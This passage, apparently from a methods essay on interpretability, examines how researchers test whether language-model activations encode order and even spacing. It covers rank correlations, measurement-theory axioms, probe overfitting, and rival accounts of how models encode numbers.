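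Singh takes the weak correlation for months as a sign that the model represents them as a loop. But a model that kept the months in no particular arrangement would also produce a weak correlation. Stronger evidence for a loop would be two directions in which the months go once around in calendar order, with December next to January. The random-walk comparison is needed here too, because a walk that returns to its starting point also forms a loop on its first two principal components.

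Longitude needs the same care, because places at 179° east and 179° west are only two degrees apart although their coordinates differ by 358. The scale usually breaks at 180°, which runs mostly through the Pacific, so this affects few cities. If we counted from 0 to 360 starting at Greenwich instead, London and Cambridge would fall at opposite ends of the scale. A study of places within the contiguous United States avoids the issue, since their longitudes cover only part of the circle.

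Ranking items in a cycle, such as the months, is reasonable when the question specifies a starting point. "Which comes first in the calendar year, March or May?" has a definite answer because the calendar year starts in January, and a component could represent that order. The ordinal claim should then be about position in the calendar year.

### Pooling groups

A correlation can also change sign when a researcher combines groups, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) give an example in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*. They trained three multilingual models to recognise names in one African language and tested them in another, to see whether a model did better when its internal representations of the two languages were more closely aligned. They measured alignment by how much more similar a sentence was to its translation than to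 sentences in general.

Within each model, the Spearman correlation between alignment and performance was positive, ranging from 0.37 to 0.60. When Idris and colleagues pooled all 396 results, it was −0.18. AfriBERTa had the highest average alignment and the lowest average performance, Serengeti showed the opposite pattern, and these differences between models outweighed the relationship within them. Idris and colleagues conclude that researchers must analyse each model separately. That is right for their purpose, because someone choosing a language to train on has usually already chosen a model.

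Pooling can also create an order that no group has. Suppose three painters born in 1800, 1820 and 1840 have readouts of 3, 2 and 1, and three footballers born in 1960, 1980 and 2000 have readouts of 9, 8 and 7. Within each profession, the readout falls as birth year rises, but the pooled Spearman correlation is 0.54 because the component distinguishes footballers from painters and the footballers were born later.

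If the claim is that the readout rises with birth year across all people, pairs from different professions count too, and the component orders nine of the fifteen pairs correctly. It would work well for guessing the century in which a person was born. But the claim that the component represents birth year also needs evidence that the order holds among people of the same profession. In a network, the prompt's wording, its language and the length of a name can all confound the comparison as profession does here.

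### Ordered labels in models that read images

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, tested whether activations for single inputs encode order. They showed images to models that process both images and text, and trained linear probes on the activation just before the answer. The labels were eight age groups for faces, five grades of diabetic eye disease, five decades for old photographs and five levels of aesthetic quality. Rank correlation suits these labels well because it doesn't assume equal spacing. The age groups, for example, are unevenly spaced in years (0–2, 4–6, 8–13 and so on).

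The paper reports the Spearman correlation between the probe's output and the label for images outside the training set. Many images share a label, and these ties keep the highest possible correlation below 1.

| Images | Highest Spearman correlation in any of three models | Highest possible with these ties |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, by age | 0.938 | 0.98 |
| Photographs, by decade | 0.843 | 0.98 |
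| Photographs, by aesthetic quality | 0.919 | About 0.98 |
| Retinas, by disease grade | 0.758 | 0.77 |

Li and colleagues used scores on the test images to choose the best layer and, for three of the four datasets, the best version of each probe. This makes the figures somewhat too high, especially for decades and aesthetic quality, where the test sets had only 265 and 207 images. But neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the choice can't account for most of the correlation. The evidence of order is strong for faces, where the correlation in Qwen3-VL rose from 0.68 in layer 2 to 0.94 in layer 20 on a test set of about 3,700 images.

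The rank correlation for retinas is almost as high as it can be, although it looks like the weakest result in the table. About 73 percent of the images show healthy eyes and are tied at grade 0. A readout that separated healthy from diseased eyes perfectly but put the four grades of disease in random order would score 0.755, and one that put every grade in the right order would score only 0.774. The rank correlation is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model keeps the order of the disease grades. The share of correctly ordered pairs among diseased eyes would measure that directly.

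It is also odd that the correlation in all three models is already about 0.75 in layer 2 and hardly changes after that. A readout that confused only the mildest cases with healthy eyes, and was otherwise perfect, would score 0.62, so the probes must be separating nearly all the mild cases from healthy eyes by layer 2. With a neutral prompt that asked only for a caption, the correlation stayed below 0.37 in every layer. Li and colleagues suggest that order emerges in the middle and later layers, after the model has combined picture and text, which fits the results for faces but not for retinas. Until someone explains the early plateau, an unnoticed shortcut in the data remains a possible explanation.

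A model could have the order in its activations and still answer poorly. When Li and colleagues asked models directly for a label, the models were 16 to 77 percentage points less accurate than the probes. The wording of the question explained part of the gap. For retinas, a more detailed prompt raised the models' accuracy to between 80 and 84 percent, compared with 84 to 91 percent for the probes, though answering "healthy" every time would score 73 percent. Steering along the probe's direction helped much less with identifying the decade of a photograph. With steering, Qwen3-VL answered correctly 41 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a probe on its activations.

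## What an interval scale requires

Rank correlations between a readout and birth year ignore spacing, so they cannot support an interval claim. Comparisons of order can still establish spacing if they compare gaps instead of positions. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of a listener who hears two pairs of tones and judges which pair is further apart in pitch. The listener never measures a gap, but with enough consistent judgments we can work out where the tones lie on a scale once we choose its zero and unit.

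### Ordering the gaps

Write $ab \succsim cd$ for "the step up from $b$ to $a$ is at least as large as the step up from $d$ to $c$", and $ab \sim cd$ if the two steps match. A downward step counts as negative. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave the standard axioms in 1971, and *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), an economics paper, uses them to measure attitudes to uncertainty:

- Weak order: the relation $\succsim$ between steps is transitive and connected.
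- Reversal: if $ab \succsim cd$, then $dc \succsim ba$.
- Concatenation: if $ab \succsim a'b'$ and $bc \succsim b'c'$, then $ac \succsim a'c'$. Joining two larger steps gives a larger total than joining two smaller ones.
- Solvability: if $ab \succsim cd \succsim aa$, there are objects $x$ and $y$ with $ax \sim cd \sim yb$. We can mark off a copy of the smaller step inside the larger one, starting from either end.
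- Archimedean condition: an endless series of equal steps, like the marks on a ruler, cannot fit between two fixed objects.

If all five hold, there is a mapping $\varphi$ such that

$$ab \succsim cd \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \varphi(a)-\varphi(b) \geq \varphi(c)-\varphi(d),$$

and any other such mapping has the form $\alpha\varphi + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$. That is an interval scale.

The axioms guarantee that some spacing exists, but not which one. For example, two people are asked which number is a step up from 100 that matches the step from 10 to 20. One answers 110 and the other answers 200. Both know the order of the numbers, and both can satisfy all the axioms. If the second person always matches ratios, 10 to 20 matches 100 to 200, and 20 to 40 matches 200 to 400. Concatenation then requires 10 to 40 to match 100 to 400, and it does, because both steps are fourfold. This person's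 scale is $\varphi(n) = \log n$. If the first person always matches differences, their scale is $\varphi(n) = n$. To show that a readout keeps the ordinary spacing of numbers, a researcher therefore has to show that it gives the answer 110 as well as satisfying the axioms.

A third person matches the interval from 10 to 20 with the interval from 100 to 110, and 20 to 40 with 110 to 130, but matches 10 to 40 with 100 to 400. By concatenation, the first two matches imply that 10 to 40 should match 100 to 130, so no scale can represent all three answers.

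A shorter test is to compare midpoints. The midpoint between 10 and 1,000 is 505 on the first person's scale and 100 on the second's. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) proves that when the objects form a continuum and two continuous scales put them in the same order, the scales agree on every midpoint only if one is a positive linear function of the other.

The comparisons can also come from choices. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, imagine giving someone a toaster and a floor waxer, then offering to swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The choice shows which swap is the larger improvement. Their axioms compare the sizes of gaps regardless of direction, so they suit distances. But one axiom requires a midpoint between any two objects, and therefore infinitely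 many objects. They acknowledge that a set of six appliances cannot satisfy it.

A readout can rank all the differences within a finite set correctly and still distort their relative sizes. Suppose four people born in 1900, 1920, 1950 and 1990 have readouts of 0, 2, 11 and 21. The six differences in birth year, from smallest to largest, are 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90. The corresponding differences in readout are 2, 9, 10, 11, 19 and 21, which are in the same order. Yet the gap between the first two people is 22 percent of the whole range in years and under 10 percent in the readout.

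Equal gaps are more informative. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies when equalities among finitely many gaps determine the size of every gap, up to the choice of unit. For five evenly spaced years, three equalities between neighbouring gaps are enough. But gaps in real readouts are almost never exactly equal, so a researcher has to decide how close counts as equal.

### Distances between activations

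Representational similarity analysis applies this idea to activations. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers have used it to compare brain areas and individuals (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*). For birth years, we would calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of people and the difference between their birth years, then correlate the two lists, often with Spearman's coefficient. Diego-Simón and colleagues' distance score is a statistic of this kind.

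Component B has readouts of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 30, and component C has readouts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both have a Spearman correlation of 1 with birth year. The Spearman correlation between the ten pairwise differences in readout and the ten in birth year is still 1 for C but 0.71 for B. This correlation can detect uneven spacing because cubing a readout changes the order of the differences between its values.

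Component B's score is fairly high because order alone determines the result of many of the comparisons. If one person was born before a second and the second before a third, the gap between the first and third is the largest whatever the spacing. With a large number of evenly spaced years, a readout that more than doubled at every step would still score about 0.47, so that is a better baseline than 0 for judging a claim about spacing.

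Applying the method to whole activations requires a justified measure of distance. Suppose a model's activations for three people are (0, 0), (1, 3) and (4, 0), where the first coordinate tracks birth year and the second tracks something else. By straight-line distance, the first person is 3.2 from the second and 4 from the third. If we double the second coordinate and halve the weights that read it, the network computes the same thing, leaving aside normalisation. But the first person is now 6.1 from the second and still 4 from the third, so the order of the distances has reversed. Cosine distance, a common alternative, depends only on the angle between activations, so it would not distinguish between years if a component represented later ones by longer vectors in the same direction.

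Gustav Fechner faced this problem in the nineteenth century when he measured the distance between two sensations by counting the just noticeable differences between them. If the smallest noticeable increase is a fixed proportion of the stimulus, this method gives a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 100 to 200. Luce and Suppes object that Fechner gave no evidence that just noticeable differences are equal steps. A researcher who measures the gap between two birth years by how well a probe distinguishes them makes a similar assumption.

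The activations must also lie along a straight line for the distances between them to support a claim about a readout. On a line, the distance from the first point to the third is the sum of the two distances in between. On a curve it is less, because the straight path from the first to the third doesn't pass through the second. For example, if the activations for five evenly spaced years lie at equal intervals around a semicircle of radius 1, the first and last are 2 apart, but the four distances between neighboring years add up to about 3.06.

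| Steps apart | Distance along the arc | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 2.00 |

The straight-line distances are in the right order, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But the readouts along the diameter are −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1, so the end gaps are less than half the size of the middle ones. A random walk with equal steps at right angles to one another also scores 1, because points $k$ steps apart are $\sqrt{k}$ step lengths from each other. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the points are evenly spaced along any single direction, or rule out mere similarity between neighbours.

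The concatenation axiom can detect some curves. If the path turns a sharp corner, with activations at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2), all neighbouring distances are 1. The axiom therefore requires all two-step distances to match, but the first and third points are 2 apart while the second and fourth are only 1.41 apart. The semicircle passes this test because it bends by the same amount everywhere. To detect that bend, we have to check whether the shorter distances sum to the longer ones, which uses their sizes as well as their order.

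More tightly wound curves, such as the one Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts, can put very different values close together, so that even the order of the distances is wrong. For a claim about a single readout, the simplest solution is to use differences along the readout's direction, which are always additive.

### Counting the comparisons that agree

Soares and colleagues propose two statistics that count agreements between two sets of distances. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) takes four different items and asks whether both sets agree on which of two separate pairs is further apart:

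$$\text{QSI} = P\big[\operatorname{sign}(d_X(i,j) - d_X(k,l)) = \operatorname{sign}(d_Y(i,j) - d_Y(k,l))\big].$$

The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) measures whether two sets of distances match on which of two items is closer to a third. Soares and colleagues designed the indices to compare two representations, but we can use differences in birth year as one of the sets.

They show that unrelated representations score about one half on either index if ties are rare, whatever the number of items or dimensions. The expected score of some popular alternatives varies greatly with both. The indices are also resistant to outliers. If 2 percent of 1,000 items move arbitrarily far, about 94 percent of triplets contain none of them, so the TSI between the original and altered sets is at least about 0.94. Estimating the indices also takes little computation. By their formula, a random sample of 18,445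 triplets gives the TSI to within 0.01 with 95 percent probability, however large the dataset.

One half is too low a baseline for a claim about spacing, though. Among any three people with different birth years, the earliest and the latest are each closer to the middle one than to each other. Only whether the middle person is closer to the earliest or the latest depends on spacing. A readout that keeps the order therefore has a TSI of at least two thirds, and by a similar argument its QSI is at least one third. For a large number of years, a readout that more than doubled from each year to the next would have a TSI of about 0.83 and a QSI of about 0.67.

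Ties cause trouble as well, because evenly spaced years have many equal gaps and a real readout has almost none.

| Readout for five evenly spaced years | Spearman, positions | Spearman, distances | TSI | QSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 30 (component B) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (component C) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Component C with tiny irregularities, so that no two gaps are equal | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

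Irregularities too small to matter lower C's QSI from 1 to 0.60, which is not far above B's. Soares and colleagues' own example shows the same sensitivity. They take points at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, where $D$ is large, and move the last point to $D+1$. The TSI stays at 1, but the QSI falls to one third because two of the three comparisons become ties. Moving the last point to $D+1.1$ instead would have left the QSI at 1, although the gap between the last two points would have shrunk almost as much.

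### Measuring one factor against another

Additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, can establish spacing without any direct comparison of gaps. It applies when two factors jointly affect an outcome and we can put the outcomes in order. Luce and Suppes give the example of loudness, which depends on both the intensity and the frequency of a tone. The aim is to find a number for each level $a$ of the first factor and each level $x$ of the second such that

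$$(a,x) \succsim (b,y) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \psi_A(a)+\psi_X(x) \geq \psi_A(b)+\psi_X(y).$$

If these numbers exist, and the factors have enough levels, both factors are on interval scales with a common unit.

Steering could supply the data. Suppose we ask a model whether a person was born before or after 1950, using three prompts about different people, and steer along a birth-year direction at three doses. The outcome is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "after" minus its raw score for "before". Here are invented results:

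| | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Prompt 3 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 19.6 |

The outcomes must first satisfy independence: the prompts must come in the same order at every dose, and the doses in the same order for every prompt. On a graph with one curve per prompt, the curves would never cross. This table satisfies independence, but that isn't enough for an additive scale. Double cancellation is also necessary. Writing $p$ for prompts and $d$ for doses, it requires that

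$$\text{if } (p_2,d_1) \succsim (p_1,d_2) \text{ and } (p_3,d_2) \succsim (p_2,d_3), \text{ then } (p_3,d_1) \succsim (p_1,d_3).$$

If each outcome is the sum of a prompt value and a dose value, the third inequality follows from adding the first two, because the values for $p_2$ and $d_2$ appear on both sides and cancel. So if changing from prompt 1 to prompt 2 outweighs raising the dose from low to medium, and changing from prompt 2 to prompt 3 outweighs raising it from medium to high, then changing from prompt 1 to prompt 3 must outweigh raising it from low to high.

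In the table, 0.9 is greater than 0.4 and 10.0 is greater than 8.1, so additivity requires 6.4 to be at least as large as 3.6, which it is. One additive solution gives the prompts the values 0, 3 and 8 and the doses the values 0, 2 and 6. Each logit difference is then the square of the sum of its prompt and dose values, divided by ten. The high dose seems to have a much larger effect on prompt 3 than on prompt 1, but that difference disappears when we take square roots.

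Suppose the result for prompt 1 at the high dose were 7.0 instead of 3.6. The values would still rise along every row and column, but double cancellation would fail because 6.4 is less than 7.0. No increasing transformation of the logit differences could then make the effects of prompt and dose additive.

Passing double cancellation on a single table of this size is weak evidence. Nine different outcomes can be arranged in 42 ways that rise along every row and column, and 36 of these satisfy double cancellation, so a random arrangement that satisfied independence would pass 86 percent of the time. Larger tables allow many more checks. Luce and Suppes point out that with three or more factors, a suitably general form of independence makes a separate test of double cancellation unnecessary, so also varying the question's wording could help.

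Experimenters can also measure the spacing of the dose more directly, because they can set it to any value. For example, two prompts might differ only in the person, one born in 1900 and the other in 1920.

1. Find the dose $\alpha_1$ at which the 1900 prompt gives the same logit difference as the 1920 prompt with no steering.
2. Find the dose $\alpha_2$ at which the 1900 prompt gives the same logit difference as the 1920 prompt at dose $\alpha_1$.
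3. Continue in the same way to get $\alpha_3$, $\alpha_4$ and so on.

Each increase in dose compensates for the same change of person, so if the effects are additive, the doses $0, \alpha_1, \alpha_2, \ldots$ are equally spaced in effect. Adding $\alpha$ times a direction of length one raises the readout by exactly $\alpha$. So if $\alpha_2$ is twice $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_3$ is three times $\alpha_1$, equal steps in the readout have equal effects on the model. We could then check whether changing from a person born in 1920 to one born in 1940 also takes a dose of $\alpha_1$ to match. If it does, the two twenty-year gaps have equal effects on the model's answers, which a distance between activations can't show.

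### Noise and missing levels

The studies of ordered attributes described earlier relied mainly on rank correlations, probes and principal components, which don't test concatenation or double cancellation. These axioms are hard to test because they are exact and real data are noisy. If each entry in the failing table had a standard error of 0.5, with independent normal errors, and the true values were those shown, the comparison of 6.4 with 7.0 would come out the other way about one time in five, hiding the violation. Noise can also create violations, and in a large table a few are likely even if the underlying effects are perfectly additive. Researchers therefore need a statistical test of whether there are more violations than noise would produce.

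With fixed weights and the same input, a model gives essentially the same logits every time, so a single table has almost no measurement error, which is an advantage over human subjects. The noise comes from the choice of prompts, so a violation can be real for one set of prompts and still not hold for others.

Solvability is harder to test because it requires that a matching object exist. Even if no person in the sample has an activation that marks off the required gap, someone outside the sample might. The Archimedean condition concerns infinite sequences, and Luce and Suppes say the version for joining rods is not directly testable. Steering makes solvability easier to test because an experimenter can vary the dose almost continuously to look for a match. But a large dose may push activations outside the range in which the model works normally, and if the output collapses there, a match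 at that dose provides little evidence about how the model uses its ordinary readouts.

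## Linear probes and the dispute over how language models encode numbers

Researchers rarely check the axioms of an interval scale. They more often base claims about spacing inside language models on the R² of a linear probe, which compares the probe's squared errors with those from guessing the average label every time. If birth years have a standard deviation of thirty years, an R² of 0.91 means the probe is typically off by about nine years. A high R² shows that some weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, plus a constant, comes close to the label for the items tested. How much we learn from that depends on how many coordinates the probe could use and whether it was trained on those items.

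### How a probe can fit any labels

Suppose we stack $n$ activations with $d$ coordinates each as the rows of a matrix $H$. If the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then a linear probe can fit any labels $y$ exactly. Linear independence requires $d \geq n$.

To prove this, we first show that the square matrix $HH^\top$ has an inverse. If $HH^\top v = 0$ for some $v$, then $v^\top HH^\top v = |H^\top v|^2 = 0$, so $H^\top v = 0$. But $H^\top v$ is a weighted sum of the activations, with the entries of $v$ as weights. Because the activations are independent, the sum can be zero only if every weight is zero, so $v = 0$ and the inverse exists. We can therefore choose

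$$w = H^\top (HH^\top)^{-1} y, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad Hw = HH^\top (HH^\top)^{-1} y = y.$$

Every error is zero, so R² is 1.

The proof does not require the labels to have any connection with the activations. For example, suppose a model's activations for three people are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If the people were born in 1900, 1920 and 1940, the weights 1900, 20 and 20 reproduce the years. The weights 7.550, 0.010 and 0.010 reproduce the years' natural logarithms to three decimals. If we shuffle the years to 1940, 1900 and 1920, the weights 1940, −40 and 20 reproduce the shuffled years.

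Overfitting begins well before this limit. When a probe with $d$ independent coordinates is fitted to shuffled labels for $n$ people, its expected R² on the training data is $d/(n-1)$. With 500 coordinates and 1,000 people, that is about 0.5.

### Testing on new numbers

The usual remedy is to fit the probe on some items and calculate R² on others. If the labels are shuffled, this held-out R² is around zero or below. When there are few items, researchers can use cross-validation, fitting the probe repeatedly and leaving out a different item each time.

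A probe's held-out score applies only to inputs like those in the held-out set. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to predict the logarithm of a number. In Mistral-7B, R² was above 0.998 on new numbers in their synthetic prompts, which mixed ordinary and scientific notation. When they trained on one notation and tested on the other, R² fell to 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation they trained on. It was 0.51 for numbers in real scientific papers, even with a probe trained on such papers.

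Order can also fail outside the tested range. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked six models to count identical items and fitted linear readouts of the count at lengths the models could handle. In all six models, the last-layer readout fell as the true count rose beyond those lengths.

Regularisation limits overfitting during training. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the squared errors plus $\lambda|w|^2$, which favours small weights among those that fit about equally well. If the penalty is weak, a probe with more dimensions than training examples can still fit shuffled labels almost perfectly, so a regularised probe still needs a held-out test.

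Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a further check, the control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best strategy on a control task is to memorise the labels of the training words and guess the most common label for the rest. If the test contains only new numbers, every probe must fail on the random labels, so the control adds little.

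A control is more useful when it keeps part of the real structure. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. Their control label was a random number with as many digits as the numbers in the problem. The probes predicted the real numbers better than the control numbers, so they were detecting more than the number of digits.

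How often a probe's predictions fall within 1 percent of the true number is more informative than its R². If the data contain equally many numbers of each length, a probe that detected only the number of digits would have an R² of about 0.99 for the numbers' logarithms, because nearly all the variation is between lengths. Its predictions would be within 1 percent of the true number only about once in a hundred tries. Zhu and colleagues' probes had high R² at every layer, but their predictions were that close for fewer than half of the numbers.

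### Even or logarithmic spacing

A readout that follows the logarithm of a number can also correlate well with the number itself. For values $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance of $x$ and $\ln x$ is 1/4, and their variances are 1/12 and 1. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{1/4}{\sqrt{1/12}} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \approx 0.87,$$

and R² is 0.75. The result is the same for values between 0 and 1,000, since rescaling $x$ only adds a constant to its logarithm. Yet on this readout the step from 1 to 10 is as large as the step from 100 to 1,000.

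Linear and logarithmic codes are practically identical over a narrow range. For years from 1900 to 2000, the correlation between the year and its logarithm is 0.99998, and a line fitted to convert the logarithms back into years is always off by less than half a year. Real probes for birth years are off by several years, so they cannot be used to determine whether a model stores the year or its logarithm. Numbers from 1 to 1,000 are much better for distinguishing the two codes.

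Even with a wide range of numbers and perfect held-out scores, there may be no single answer to whether a component encodes numbers linearly or logarithmically. Suppose a component represents the number $n$ by the activation $(n, \log n)$. A probe trained to predict $n$ uses only the first coordinate, a probe trained to predict $\log n$ uses only the second, and both have an R² of 1 on new numbers. The first readout is evenly spaced and the second is logarithmically spaced, so the component's spacing is undefined until someone picks a direction.

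Choosing the direction of greatest variation doesn't remove the difficulty, because that direction depends on how the coordinates are scaled. For numbers up to 1,000, it nearly coincides with the first coordinate, but the second could vary more if it were rescaled and the weights that read it were changed to compensate. It is still legitimate to ask whether a quantity dominates the variation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) calls a model a "linear world model" of a variable only if that variable spans the dominant directions of variation, and warns that a high R² is consistent with another explanation.

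### Four accounts of number encoding

Besides Zhu and colleagues, three groups have published accounts that others cite as rivals. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly logarithmic spacing. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports a separate circle for each digit. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports waves of several frequencies.

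| Study | Numbers examined | Main statistics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuabeh and colleagues | Up to 20, and near 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten | Spearman correlation for order, growth rate of successive steps for spacing | Mostly ordered, with steps that stay about equal or shrink at each power of ten |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two to ten digits, in addition problems | Pearson correlation and held-out R² for the logarithm | High at every layer |
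| Levy and Geva | 1 to 2,000 | Share of held-out numbers with every digit right | 0.91 in Llama 3 8B, 0.92 in Mistral 7B |
| Kadlčík and colleagues | 0 to 999, as the vectors that enter the first layer | Share of held-out numbers recovered exactly | Nearly perfect in most models |

The first two accounts don't conflict. Zhu and colleagues trained all their probes to predict $\log_2 x$, because the raw numbers covered too wide a range for stable regression. They use "linearly" to mean that a linear probe does as well as a small neural network. If a linear probe recovers the logarithm along some direction, the numbers are spaced logarithmically along it, so their result, if anything, supports AlQuabeh and colleagues.

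AlQuabeh and colleagues measured spacing more directly. They averaged the readouts in each group of numbers and fitted the steps between successive averages with $\alpha\beta^i$. For groups near powers of ten, $\beta$ is 10 if the readout spaces numbers evenly, because each step is ten times the last, and 1 if the readout is logarithmic, because the steps are equal. Along the first principal component, $\beta$ ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 across six models. With partial least squares, which uses the numbers themselves to choose the direction, $\beta$ ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Mistral-7B had a $\beta$ of 1.05 by the first method and 14.87 (standard deviation 8.28) by the second, although the two figures come from different layers.

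They regard the first method as faithful to the model's geometry and the second as a distortion. Using the labels to choose a direction does favour even spacing, but that direction is still present in the activations. Later layers could use it as easily as the first principal component, which accounted for 31 to 60 percent of the variation.

Their control with random letter strings, grouped by length to match the numbers, also weakens the case in some models. In Pythia-2.8B, the strings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 and a $\beta$ of 0.53, compared with 0.94 and 0.54 for numbers. String length could therefore explain most of that model's number line, but not that of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.95 for numbers and 0.11 for letters.

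The reported $\beta$ for birth years in Llama-3.1-8B is 0.50, calculated from four equally sized groups of people. A logarithmic code would give about 0.99 if the groups were evenly spaced over a single century. If the groups contained equal numbers of people and most of the celebrities in the sample were recent, the later groups would be closer together in time, and even a readout that spaced years evenly would have a $\beta$ below 1.

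Levy and Geva started from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, its errors were mostly exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. They trained probes that map a digit $t$ to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right),$$

so that 9 is next to 0. A probe that instead put all the numbers on one large circle recovered fewer than 1 percent of them exactly.

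High exact accuracy for digits and a high R² for magnitude can easily occur together. An error of 2 percent turns 500 into 510 but hardly affects R² when numbers range over several powers of ten. Conversely, a linear probe could predict numbers from 0 to 999 with an R² of 0.63 in a model that had only the three digit circles and no number line, because position along one axis of each circle rises with the digit over part of its range.

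A code made entirely of waves can be perfectly linear if it has enough of them. If each digit also had waves with periods of 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, its nine coordinates could reproduce any function of the digit, including the digit itself. The number would then be an exact weighted sum of 27 coordinates, and a linear probe would have an R² of 1, even on new numbers.

Kadlčík and colleagues compared probes built on waves, binary digits, a straight line and a logarithm. The wave probe did best, and its accuracy fell to zero when they shuffled which vector belonged to which number. The fairest comparison is with the binary probe, which has the same design and differs only in the pattern built into it. The model OLMo 2 32B fitted the waves poorly but made almost no mistakes in addition. In a later paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues,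 2025), much of the same group tested ordinary text and activations from every layer. Wave probes recovered more than 80 percent of held-out numbers in nearly all cases.

The presence of peaks in a frequency spectrum is a weaker statistic and would not have supported this conclusion. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, and a transformer on the same data. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a probe for the last digit did no better than chance on the LSTM and did well on the transformer.

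There is also some evidence that models use the periodic codes. Levy and Geva shifted one digit by five along its circle, and the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that wave probes trained on addition could steer a Llama model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. Levy and Geva allow that a model may hold several redundant codes.

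### Cacioli's comparison of distances

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to resolve the dispute with methods from the study of human perception. He used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. For each item, he averaged the activations from five sentences in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. The 26 numbers give 325 distances. Ranking these distances gives evidence about how the numbers are spaced, because uneven spacing changes which distances are larger.

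He compared three rules for the distance between $n_1$ and $n_2$:

- Linear: $|n_1 - n_2|$
- Logarithmic: $|\log n_1 - \log n_2|$
- Power: $|n_1^\beta - n_2^\beta|$, with $\beta$ chosen to fit the data

The 325 distances are not independent, since each number contributes to 25 of them. Cacioli therefore used Mantel tests, which randomly reassign the 26 numbers to the activations, recalculate the correlation, and count how often it is at least as high as the real one. With 10,000 reassignments, the logarithmic rule passed at every layer he tested. This shows that the distances are related to magnitude, but an evenly spaced readout would also pass, so the evidence about spacing comes from comparing the rules.

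| Numbers in Llama, layers with the best fit | Logarithmic rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the distances | 0.93–0.96 | 0.51–0.69 |
| R² | 0.83–0.88 | 0.14–0.32 |

Across both models, all three domains and 16 later layers, the correlation for the logarithmic rule ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, and the linear rule never fitted best. The fitted exponent for numbers was about 0.01, which makes the power rule almost the same as the logarithmic one. For durations in Llama, a power rule fitted slightly better in nine of the 16 layers. The logarithmic rule also fitted better than the linear one in Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, but the correlations were weaker, up to 0.79 before the final layer.

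The models' answers were less consistent. Llama correctly picked the larger of two expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" 78.5 percent of the time, and Mistral did so 74.8 percent of the time. For durations and lengths, both scored between 47 and 50 percent, no better than guessing. Cacioli concludes that a model can have orderly distances between its internal representations without being able to use them.

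That conclusion is plausible, but Cacioli's evidence for it is weak. The durations and lengths came in mixed units, so the models had to convert them before comparing. He had planned to switch to a single unit if activations for equal amounts in different units were dissimilar. They were, but he did not run the single-unit version. The mixed units also complicate the distances, because seconds, minutes, hours and days are already in order of length, and a component that detected only the unit would produce much of the logarithmic pattern. The form of the question mattered too, since Mistral scored 50 percent on one set of comparisons between ordinary numerals and 99.4 percent on another.

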